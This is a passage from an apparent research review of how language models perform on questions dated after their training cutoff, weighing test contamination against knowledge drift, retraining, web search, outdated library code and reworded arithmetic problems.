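Post-cutoff decay is a lower score on questions dated after a model's training cutoff than on questions dated before it. Many researchers treat it as a sign of contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data, though it looks like direct evidence of temporal drift. If they are right, the model's score on the older questions was too high, and the model has not become worse at anything.

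If drift caused the drop, the model will keep losing accuracy until its developer updates it. If the model did better before the cutoff because it had memorised those questions, the lower score is the accurate measure of its ability and should stay about the same.

### Three explanations and their predictions

The score may also fall because the newer questions are harder. Contest organisers may set tougher problems over time, or the mix of topics may change.

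| | The world changed | Older questions leaked | Newer questions are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the score falls | Gradually, with distance from the cutoff | Sharply, at each model's own cutoff | At the same calendar date for all models |
| Questions affected | Those that need recent knowledge | Those with public text or answers | All the newer ones |
| Effect of rewording | Decay remains | Decay shrinks | Decay remains |
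| People's scores | Steady, if they follow the news | Steady | Also fall |

Real results are rarely this clear, because drift and contamination both depend on the cutoff. Cutoffs are blurred, so the benefit of a leak can also fade gradually. For questions about events, the two are hard even to define separately. If a model was trained on reports of an election result, knowing the result is useful knowledge in a current affairs quiz but a leaked answer in a forecasting test.

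Scores can also change with the date of the questions for reasons unrelated to the cutoff, as the GPT-5.6 results showed. Thomas and colleagues found the same for two Gemma 3 models. Their accuracy at telling true Reddit posts from fake ones rose substantially across posts from 2012 to 2019, all of which were written years before the models' cutoff.

### Release dates as a test for leaked problems

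*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) is a programming benchmark built to expose contamination. It contains 511 problems from contests held on three websites between May 2023 and May 2024, each with its contest date. A model whose training ended before a contest cannot have learned that contest's problems from the web. Each model wrote ten programs per problem, and its score was the share that passed every test. The researchers look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff, and they use only the later problems to compare models fairly.

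In early tests, a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60 percent of the May 2023 problems from the website LeetCode and almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5 percent on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3 percent on later ones. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its stated cutoff in late 2023.

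Contamination is the best explanation for DeepSeek's drop. A contest problem from September needs much the same algorithms as one from May, so drift should matter little. Harder problems are an unlikely cause, because GPT-4 Turbo showed no comparable drop, and its training data ended before the first of these contests. The DeepSeek model's scores also stayed fairly level on problems from another website, AtCoder, as they would if only LeetCode's problems had got into its training data. The size of the drop is less certain, since the benchmark had fewer than 20 LeetCode problems a month on average.

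Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, later put this kind of comparison on a firmer footing. They took the problems from 160 days before and after a model's cutoff and compared its change in score with that of models whose training data ended after the last problem:

jump = (A before − A after) − (B before − B after)

Here A is the tested model's score and B is the comparison models' average score. If the later problems are harder, both scores fall and the subtraction removes the effect. GPT-4o had a jump of 9.0 points at its own cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of 9.5. Neither had a significant jump at any other date tested, though Claude's result became borderline once the researchers accounted for each problem's difficulty.

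Newer models showed little sign of the same problem. The jump was 0.5 points for GPT-5 Mini and −0.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K2, neither distinguishable from zero. For GPT-5 it was −11.9 points, because the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 did on the later problems. The GPT-5 result, which a leak can't explain, shows that the method fails when models respond differently to a change in the problems.

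Researchers can no longer use LiveCodeBench to distinguish drift from memorised questions in the leading models of 2026, because its public problems end in April 2025, before those models' cutoffs. GPT-5.5, for example, has a cutoff of December 2025. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52 percent as of September, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so high. There is no reason to doubt that a model with such a score programs well, but researchers can't use the problems' release dates to determine how much of the score comes from memory.

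More recent dated benchmarks give mixed results. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases from after their cutoffs than on the full set, and the largest drop was about 4 percent. The paper attributes the pattern to both contamination and outdated knowledge, but the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published research findings, groups tasks by difficulty before comparing older and newer ones. An agent running GPT-5 scored 61.8 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 61.6 on easy tasks from after it. It did worse on newer tasks of medium difficulty and better on newer hard ones. With only 40 tasks, the benchmark could easily miss a modest effect.

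Test designers can also check directly whether old and new tasks are alike. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), a benchmark of operating-system crashes, compares the human repairs from before and after the cutoff. Repairs of five lines or fewer made up 42 percent of the older set and 47 percent of the newer one, so the newer bugs were probably not much harder.

### One set of papers, two kinds of question

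If scores fall after the cutoff because the model memorised older text, the size of the drop should depend on how the questions are written, since memory helps most when a question repeats the text. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Test of Time*, using maths and physics papers posted to arXiv from May 2023 to June 2025.

OpenAI's o4-mini turned theorems from a pool of 20,277 papers into questions with a single definite answer that took at least five steps to reach. GPT-4.1 filtered out trivial and duplicate questions, and people rejected another 47, which left 1,643 spread roughly evenly over the months. Eight models, two from each of four developers, answered them. The models' listed cutoffs fell between October 2023 and January 2025.

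Accuracy was on average 2.19 points higher after the cutoff than before it (95 percent interval 0.61 to 3.78), so there was no general decay. All eight models did better on the newer physics questions, by 3.6 points on average. In maths, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points on average, and two models did worse, Llama 3.3 70B by 5.2 points and o3-mini by 3.5.

The interval is probably too narrow because it treats the 16 results, from eight models in two subjects, as independent, even though all the models answered the same questions. If the later questions were easier, every model would improve together. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may have happened, because arXiv now receives more papers and more of them may be trivial. Easier questions could also hide a small drop caused by contamination.

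The researchers then made a second kind of question by removing five meaningful terms from a paper's abstract and asking models to fill in the blanks. They did this for 400 of their own papers and for the maths papers in an earlier study. A model graded the answers.

| Model | Papers | Blanks filled before cutoff (%) | After cutoff (%) | Change (points) | Change on theorem questions (maths, physics) |
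|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Earlier study | 48.14 | 42.89 | −5.25 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | Earlier study | 33.86 | 30.03 | −3.83 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Earlier study | 45.07 | 41.53 | −3.54 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Own set | 40.00 | 37.70 | −2.30 | +1.5, +5.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Own set | 34.20 | 32.70 | −1.50 | +4.1, +2.5 |
| o4-mini | Own set | 49.70 | 49.00 | −0.70 | +1.6, +3.7 |

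The clearest drops come from the earlier study's papers and from models that did not answer the 1,643 theorem questions. The last three rows give the fairest comparison, and the drops there are small. Even if the 2,000 blanks were split evenly around the cutoff, each change would have a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone. Still, all three models did worse on newer blanks and better on newer theorem questions.

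Drift could also explain why scores fall on fill-in-the-blank questions. Filling a gap in an abstract is close to predicting text, and excess loss grows with the number of years between the training and test data, even when the test text wasn't in the training data.

### What happens when the wording changes

Zhang and colleagues next tried to remove decay from tests known to show it. They had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same algorithm still solved them. For example, a problem about two numbers in an array that add up to a target became one about two weights with a given total. The rewriting also changed the values in the test cases. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop after their cutoffs.

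That fits contamination, since a memorised solution is harder to retrieve when the names and setting have changed. If contamination caused the drop, rewriting should lower scores on the old problems and leave scores on the new ones unchanged. But the drop could also disappear because rewriting made the newer problems easier, for instance by stating them more plainly, which would raise their scores instead. Errors in the altered test cases could also distort the comparison.

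The researchers ran a similar experiment on multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, rewriting the questions but keeping the answer options. With the rewritten questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's drop after its cutoff shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62, and GPT-4 went from a drop of 1.04 points to a gain of 2.81. GPT-4o mini still dropped 4.99 points, about two thirds of its original 7.59, as one would expect if the model lacked information about the newer events.

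To look for a link with the training data itself, the researchers turned to OLMo 2, an open model whose training documents are public. They chose 40 arXiv papers that were certainly among them and wrote one fill-in-the-blank question and one theorem question for each. They then estimated the influence of training documents on the model's answers:

influence of document z ≈ −∇f · (G + λI)⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

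L(z) is the model's loss on the document, f is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇ marks the gradient of each. G describes how the gradients change as the parameters move, and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The result estimates how much f would change if the document counted slightly more in training.

Among 10,000 sampled documents, the source paper had the most influence for 77.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5 percent of the theorem questions. It ranked in the top three for all of the fill-in-the-blank questions and a quarter of the theorem questions. The theorem questions were therefore much more weakly linked to their source papers, although 17.5 percent is still far above the 0.01 percent expected by chance. The analysis does not measure how many extra right answers the link produced, and a question that copies most of an abstract is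 bound to resemble its source.

These experiments support the view that decay depends on how much recalling exact text helps a model answer a question. They are weaker evidence about drift, because a theorem stays true and a model needs no knowledge of recent events to derive it from a question that states everything required. Scores on such questions could therefore hold steady even if scores on questions about events fell steeply.

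Zhang and colleagues also stress that a test may still be contaminated even if scores don't fall after the cutoff, and they recommend checking for contamination by other methods. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) presents a method that does not rely on falling scores. In tests of six models on benchmarks with yearly editions, the median contamination signal was 5 to 15 points lower for editions from after a model's cutoff.

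### Decay without any leak

Zhang and Stadie showed that the opposite mistake is just as easy to make. They took questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether an event would happen by a certain date, and gave them to five leading models. For each model they kept only questions that were settled at least 30 days after its cutoff, so the training data could not contain any of the outcomes. They scored each forecast against that of the crowd:

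score = (crowd's forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and a positive score means the model beat the crowd. When the researchers split each model's questions at the middle date, four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who mistook that date for the cutoff would have reported contamination in all four.

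Zhang and Stadie attribute the pattern to the models' knowledge being fresher for the earlier questions. A change in the questions or in the crowd's accuracy might also have contributed. When they limited all five models to the same few months of 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

They also proved that adding more questions cannot solve the problem. Before the cutoff, a model's measured error is its leak-free error minus the benefit of any leak, and we can observe only the difference. Suppose the measured error is 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. The leak-free error before the cutoff might have been 0.20, with a leak that lowered it by 0.05. It might equally have been 0.15 with no leak, because the model had fresher knowledge of that period. If the older questions were harder, it could have been 0.25, with a leak that lowered it by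 0.10.

Even a partial leak can greatly reduce a model's error. Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a 40 percent chance to an event that then happened, for a squared error of 0.36. If a partial memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 percent, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

### Same questions, different cutoffs

Giving the same dated questions to models with different cutoffs can help separate drift from memorisation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, while testing whether models could obey an instruction to use only knowledge from before 2023. On questions settled in the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, with training data up to about the end of that year, had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, which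 has a cutoff of September 2024. On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek's error was slightly higher, at 0.23 compared with 0.21 for GPT-5.1.

Each model's error also jumped at its own cutoff, which harder questions could not explain. Human forecasters' error rose only slightly, from 0.232 on questions from before all the models' cutoffs to 0.243 on those from after, while the models' average error rose from 0.11 to 0.24.

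Li and colleagues conclude that the models were using leaked outcomes. The size of the jumps makes this likely, but DeepSeek's training data also included more recent background news than GPT-5.1's. The comparison therefore largely rules out question difficulty as the explanation but doesn't fully separate drift from contamination.

A sudden jump is better evidence of a leak than a gradual decline, and Zhang and Stadie confirmed this by deliberately creating a leak. They trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same documents about forecasting questions, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. At the artificial cutoff, the copy trained with outcomes had a jump of 0.052, while the other had a jump of 0.012, which was indistinguishable from zero.

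Among the current models tested, only GPT-5.5 showed such a jump. Its advantage over forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time was 0.078 larger before its cutoff than after, though only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. When the comparison was with other companies' models, the jump was 0.034 and not significant. DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 had no significant jump at their cutoffs, but the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.08 to 0.11.

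A design that separates all three explanations would combine different cutoffs with different wordings. Each dated question would come in its published form and in a new, unpublished form, and people would confirm that the two were equally hard. Model A's cutoff would fall in the middle of the period and model B's after the end of it. Here are some invented scores:

| | Older questions | Newer questions | Drop |
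|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, published wording | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Model A, new wording | 72 | 60 | 12 |
| Model B, new wording | 75 | 70 | 5 |

Rewording the questions reduces model A's drop by 8 points, which is the part due to memorised text. Model B's training data cover the whole period, so its 5-point drop is due to harder questions. Subtracting both from model A's drop leaves 7 points, which are due to its missing knowledge. Supplying the relevant facts in the prompt should remove only those 7 points.

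The arithmetic is valid only if harder questions affect both models equally, which was not true of GPT-5 and its comparison models on LiveCodeBench. Testing several models with each cutoff would make this condition easier to check. The cutoff dates must also be right, and published lists disagree. Zhang and colleagues give October 2023 for DeepSeek-R1, while Li and colleagues give January 2025.

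## Do larger models, retraining or search keep knowledge up to date?

A model cannot recall an event that happened after its training data ended, however many parameters it has. Developers can train it further on newer text or let it search the web when someone asks a question. A larger model may still help, because it might guess more accurately what has changed and make better use of any text it receives.

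### What a larger model adds

*Search From the Start* (2026) compares standard language models of three sizes on FreshQA, a benchmark that groups questions by how often their answers change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without web access.

| Parameters | Facts that never change | Slow-changing facts | Fast-changing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 9.0 | 2.2 | 6.1 |
| 1.4 billion | 17.6 | 6.1 | 5.3 |
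| 3.3 billion | 23.9 | 8.3 | 4.5 |

The largest model did far better than the smallest on facts that never change. On fast-changing facts, all three models scored about 5 percent, and the slight decline with size is within the margin of error of about 4 points. All three are far smaller than commercial models, so this comparison can't show how much a leading model can infer.

Leading models sometimes work out news they have never seen. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, asked models about recent events with web access turned off. One question was which American agency had struck a Venezuelan dock that drug smugglers allegedly used. GPT-5.2 and several other models correctly guessed the CIA, which has a long history of covert operations abroad. But the question already contained most of the news. A user who asks what happened in Venezuela last month gives the model much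 less information.

Reasoning before answering can also raise scores. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 144 questions about fast-changing facts from three benchmarks. Without web access, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 22.9 to 48.6 percent, but Claude Opus 4.6's only from 20.8 to 26.4 percent. Some of GPT-5.4's gain probably comes from better recall, since 91 of the questions refer to 2025 and its training data run to August of that year.

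Size helps more clearly when a model can search. Among the Qwen3 models in the same study, web access added 4.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 13.2 for the 32-billion one and 12.5 for the 235-billion one. But better training seems to have mattered more here than extra size, since the newer Qwen3.8, with only 27 billion parameters, gained 23.6 points and reached 40.3 percent, compared with 31.2 percent for the largest Qwen3.

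### Training on newer text

The simplest way to update a model is to train a new one from scratch on old and new text together, but this is expensive. Continual pretraining instead trains the existing model further on new text. This can make the model forget or get worse at what it learned before, because the new training adjusts the same parameters that hold older knowledge.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, simulated eleven years of such updates using 114 successive copies of the web from Common Crawl, dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the earliest copy, then trained it further on each later copy in order, by the same amount each time.

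To limit forgetting, some versions mixed in older text, a method called replay. One recipe drew half of the training text from the new month and half evenly from all earlier months. Another drew equal amounts from every month to date, so by the hundredth month only 1 percent of the text was new.

For comparison, the researchers trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years. The table shows each approach's average loss minus the loss of the last model, which was trained on text from the whole period. Lower values are better.

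| Approach | Training tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Equal share for every month | 440 billion | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half new, half old | 440 billion | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half new, half old, with shrinking adjustments | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining from scratch every two years | 1.16 trillion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

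Training only on new text gave the best results for the current month but caused the most forgetting. Equal shares almost eliminated forgetting, but the model learned the new month less well. The half-and-half recipe was a good compromise. When the parameter updates also shrank over the years, this recipe matched the retrained models on earlier months and beat them on current and later ones, with 2.6 times less computing.

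That saving depends on what the comparison includes. Each retrained model was up to two years old by the time it was replaced, which is why the series did poorly on the current month. The last of them was also trained on only 220 billion tokens, half as many as the continually updated model. When the updated model was trained on 220 billion tokens too, its loss on earlier months was 0.025 higher than that of the last retrained model, so some forgetting remained.

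The right amount of old text also depends on the subject. For documentation of PyTorch, a software library from 2016, giving every month an equal share of the training text raised the loss on current pages by 0.12 compared with training on new text only. Much of the old text came from before the library existed. For answers to mathematics questions, the same mix lowered the loss by 0.055. A developer who updates one model for all subjects therefore has to compromise.

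None of these methods prepares a model for text that doesn't exist yet. Under every approach in the table, perplexity on later months was 16 to 18 percent higher than for the model that had seen the whole period. Making the model larger didn't help either. When Li and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on new text only, the models' excess losses on later months were 0.154 and 0.161, each measured against a fully trained model of the same size. The larger model did forget slightly less. The 2021 experiment on news, which compared models closer in size, showed the same steady decay.

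### How much search helps

A model with web access writes a search query and receives a list of results with a short extract from each. It can then open some of the pages or answer straight away.

FreshQA, which Tu Vu and colleagues published in 2024, was an early test of this ability. Its 600 questions stay the same while the researchers update the answers. It has since become a poor test of search, because models can answer most of its questions from memory. In the *LiveNewsBench* experiments, GPT-5.2 scored 72.2 percent on FreshQA without web access, and 47.4 percent on the fast-changing questions alone. Many of the answers change slowly, so newer training data often contain the current ones.

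Zhang and colleagues therefore generate new questions from recent news and plan to replace them every quarter. Their main results come from 200 human-checked questions about November and December 2025.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, instead collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as a footballer's club or the wording of a drug's official label. Each fact has an outdated and a current value, so the researchers can tell outdated answers from other mistakes. Hu and colleagues' 144 questions are harder, and many require a model to combine information from several pages.

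| Questions | Model | Without search (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent news | GPT-5.2 | 21.5 | 74.0 |
| Recent news | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 82.0 |
| Recent news | DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0 | 84.5 |
| Facts that changed after February 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3 | 93.5 |
| Fast-changing facts, harder questions | GPT-5.4 | 48.6 | 70.1 |
| Fast-changing facts, harder questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0 | 64.6 |
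| Fast-changing facts, harder questions | Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |

Search keeps a model's knowledge up to date far better than increasing its size does. It works best when a single page states the answer, and models make many more errors when they have to combine or compare pages.

The software that connects a model to the web can matter as much as the model. GPT-5.2's score on recent news rose from 74 to 90 percent with OpenAI's own search service, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 82 to 40 percent with Anthropic's. Zhang and colleagues could only speculate about the reasons, because the companies disclose little about these services. Some low scores came from formatting errors. Kimi K2 Thinking, which scored only 48 percent with search, wrote its search commands in the wrong format on 44 percent of the questions.

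### Why a search can still produce an old answer

In August 2026 Walters and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna the date and asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but the model searched once, opened none of the 18 results and answered yes, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

Across the models tested, answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 1.3 percent when the model opened and cited a page. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of opening pages, because the least accurate model also opened the fewest. A test with 50 claims about sport is more convincing. Google's Gemma 4 accepted 14 outdated claims when it had to find the right page among the search results, and none when the researchers put that page in the prompt. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters improved less, from 16 errors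 in 49 claims to 8.

So a model may give the old answer even when it has the right page. To see how this happens, Walters and colleagues wrote prompts that named a footballer's old club and then supplied his current Wikipedia page. They converted the models' internal states at each layer into scores for the two clubs. When the Qwen model failed, the current club scored higher at first, but the old club scored higher in the final layers. Because the prompt named the old club, the experiment can't show whether the wrong answer came from the prompt or from the model's training.

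A recent page can also mislead. For example, a 2026 page that names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most Album of the Year awards is up to date, but it doesn't settle who has won the most, because sound engineers also win the award and one may have won more often.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of such pages on GPT-5.4 Mini. It answered 70.8 percent of the questions correctly when it received only pages that supported the right answer. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6 percent, and adding a mixture of outdated and irrelevant pages reduced it to 55.6 percent. When the researchers also planted false or misdated pages, the score fell to 43.1 percent. Hiding the web addresses lowered it further to 34.0 percent, so the model's answers evidently depended partly on the pages' sources. Most natural searches return fewer planted falsehoods, but the test shows that picking the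 newest page is not enough.

Search systems can also be out of date. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a programming assistant that twice looked up the latest version of a software package in an index that no longer kept up with new releases. Many search systems also use a separate model to turn queries and documents into lists of numbers, then return the documents whose numbers best match the query's. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia, 2026) warns that these matches get worse as language and facts change, with no obvious sign of a fault.

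Poor search can make a model less accurate than no search at all. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 48.6 percent of Hu and colleagues' questions without the web, but only 41.0 percent with the search tool Tavily and 36.1 percent with DuckDuckGo. Misleading results probably caused the model to miss some questions it would otherwise have got right.

A model also needs today's date to interpret words such as "latest" or "this year". The tense experiments of van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that, without a date in the prompt, a model places the present near the end of its training data. People use models for months or years after that, so a model without the date might search for last year's results when the user wants this year's. Hu and colleagues list a wrong date in the query among the ways a search can fail.

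This is unlikely to be the main problem in their test. Of the GPT-5.4 failures they reviewed, 27.8 percent involved a flawed query or a search that missed the evidence, 88.9 percent involved a mistake after the search, and some involved both. But their prompts for the FreshQA questions stated the relevant year, and Walters and colleagues gave the date in every prompt. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model performs when it has to guess the date. Developers can easily add the date to every prompt, although the PayPal example shows that a correct date doesn't guarantee a current answer.

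### Code for outdated software libraries

Programmers build on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. The developers of a library may rename a function or change its inputs in a new version. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, give an example from a JavaScript project. When the project upgraded a library that finds files, its programmers had to replace the first of these calls with the second:

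```
glob.sync(path)    // version 8.1.0
globSync(path)     // version 10.3.3
```

A model that has mostly seen a function's original form may keep writing it after the function changes. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 29 versions of three Python libraries, without web access or extended reasoning. Models scored about the same on every version for functions that had never changed, but most did worse on newer versions for functions that had. The models' training cutoffs did not explain the decline. A likelier reason is that programmers have had less time to publish code for the newer versions, so the training data contain fewer examples.

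Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall, but the decline was almost the same at 35, 122 and 397 billion parameters. Extended reasoning raised the scores of three other models on PyTorch without slowing the decline.

The strongest recent models lost fewer points on changed functions. GPT-5.4 scored 92.0 on unchanged functions and 86.4 on changed ones, while the largest Qwen3.5 scored 80.2 and 68.9. But if we treat 100 minus the score as the error rate, errors rose by 70 percent for GPT-5.4 and 57 percent for Qwen3.5. As with typos, whether the better model is less sensitive depends on whether we measure points lost or the relative increase in errors.

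Telling a model which version to use made no measurable difference. Describing the required function raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but this is weak evidence that documentation corrects outdated knowledge. The task was to fill in a missing function call, and without the description a model had to guess what the programmer wanted to do.

Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, tested documentation more directly. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and asked 11 models with training data from 2023 or earlier to write a short program for each. Every prompt described the change briefly, and some also included the official documentation. The table shows how often GPT-4o mini, the best of these older models, wrote a program that used the change at least in part and ran without an error.

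| Type of change | Number of changes | Brief description | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed or discouraged | 45 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Function modified | 128 | 94 | 87 | 96 |
| New function | 97 | 34 | 68 | 79 |
| All | 270 | 153 (57%) | 195 (72%) | 215 (80%) |

Documentation removed about a third of the failures, and asking the model to reason and check its own code removed some more. Documentation doubled the number of successes with new functions, because the model had no other way to learn how they worked. It did not help with modified functions, perhaps because the model kept using them the way it had already learned. These counts overstate success, since a program can run without an error and still do the wrong thing.

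The other models needed documentation more. With it, the average share of programs that ignored the change fell from 25 to 7 percent across all 11 models. Among the programs that didn't ignore the change, the share that ran rose from 43 to 66 percent.

Current programming assistants can look up library versions, but they don't always do so. Sharma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 60 small programming tasks, three times each, without naming a library. It chose the expected library in 146 of the 180 runs, and in 42 of those 146 (29 percent) it specified an outdated version.

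Thirty of the 42 came from GitHub Actions, a service for automating programming chores, which has no built-in command for finding the latest version. Claude relied on memory there every time, and in one case it specified version 4 of a tool that had reached version 7. Elsewhere the rate was 10 percent, and it was zero for the main Python and JavaScript package systems, whose usual commands select the newest version automatically. An old version isn't always a mistake, since Claude sometimes chose one deliberately for compatibility with other software.

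The researchers then added a simple program outside the model that compared each version with the official register and rejected outdated ones. Claude again began with an outdated version in 42 runs, but corrected it in 39 of them.

Making existing code work with a new version is harder. Luo and colleagues gave assistants 203 real upgrades that required repairs to existing code, and let them read the libraries' documentation. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in GitHub's Copilot, completed 100. Assistants often repaired only some of the affected files. Instructions to read the upgrade guide and check the whole project raised the total to 115. Much of this work is ordinary maintenance, so outdated knowledge does not explain all the remaining failures.

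### Forecasting after the cutoff

Forecasting questions test how well a model can predict events that occur after its training. The outcomes are not in its training data, so the model has to estimate their probabilities from the information it has. Researchers usually grade these estimates by their average squared error, called the Brier score, so lower is better.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that a forecaster who always says 50 percent gets a Brier score of 0.25. Even a good forecaster can score close to that when the future is uncertain. If someone gives each of many events a 70 percent chance, and 70 percent of them happen, their score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

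*Foresight Arena* (2026) lists 2024 results on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. The best model scored 0.136 alone and 0.122 when shown the crowd's forecast (lower is better). Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096. In the Metaculus study, models did hardly better after their cutoffs than always guessing 50 percent. But human forecasters did no better on those questions, which suggests that the questions were hard, not that models had become worse at forecasting since 2024.

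Comparing a model with a crowd on the same questions avoids this problem, but requires a large test. *Foresight Arena* estimates that a forecaster's advantage over a busy prediction market is only about 0.01 to 0.03. If the difference between their squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the standard error of the average over 100 questions is 0.1/√100 = 0.01, so an advantage of 0.02 would be just large enough to detect. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 would take 400 questions.

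To forecast well, a model needs recent facts as well as good reasoning. A model whose training data end in spring may reason well about a January election and still give a poor forecast, because it doesn't know that a leading candidate withdrew in the autumn. Zhang and Stadie found that most models did better against the crowd on questions closer to their cutoffs, which fits this explanation. A search could supply the missing news if the model finds the right page and uses it.

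## Do models fail when the details of a familiar problem change?

A task variant is a changed version of a known problem, with new numbers, details or rules. Unlike a question about the news, an arithmetic problem contains everything needed to solve it, so it shouldn't require a newer model or a web search. If a model solves the published problem but fails a variant that is no harder, it may have relied on familiar details or just been unlucky, and it takes some care to tell which.

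### One problem, many versions

To make variants, researchers replace the details of a problem with blanks. Here is an invented example:

```
{Name} buys {a} boxes of {b} pencils and gives {c} pencils to a friend.
How many pencils does {Name} have left?
Answer: a × b − c
Condition: c is no larger than a × b
```

A program fills in the blanks and calculates the right answer. In the original problem, Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5, which leaves 19. The table shows how the problem could be changed.

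| Change | Variant | Right answer | What a new error would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name | Omar buys 4 boxes of 6 and gives away 5 | 19 | The model relied on the original text |
| New numbers | Mia buys 3 boxes of 8 and gives away 7 | 17 | It had memorised the answer |
| Larger numbers | Mia buys 47 boxes of 86 and gives away 295 | 3,747 | Its arithmetic is weak |
| Extra step | Mia then buys another box of 6 | 25 | It struggles with longer problems |
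| Irrelevant detail | Three of the pencils are shorter than the rest | 19 | The detail distracted it, especially if it answers 16 |
| New method | Mia gives 5 pencils to each friend she meets until she has fewer than 5 | 4 | It applied the familiar method |

Changing one detail of a problem can have several effects. For example, the new numbers are often larger than the old ones, so a model could score lower either because it had memorised the original answers or because it is weak at arithmetic.

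### Apple's test

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple built the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, by turning 100 of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems into templates. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions, keeping the numbers close to the original range, and checked ten examples of each template by hand. In October 2024 they reported results for 25 models, with eight solved examples in every prompt.

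They also made longer versions. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second extra clause takes 25 percent off bills over $10, which reduces the total to $18. A separate set of questions adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models.

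| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

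Most models did worse on the variants than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data. They also concluded, much more broadly, that language models cannot reason logically and instead try to reproduce reasoning steps from their training data.

Some columns of the table support that conclusion better than others. With new names and numbers, weaker models had the larger drops, and GPT-4o's score hardly changed. Extra clauses add steps, so those questions are harder for anyone. The irrelevant clause lowered scores by far the most, even though it adds no steps.

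### Was the drop more than chance?

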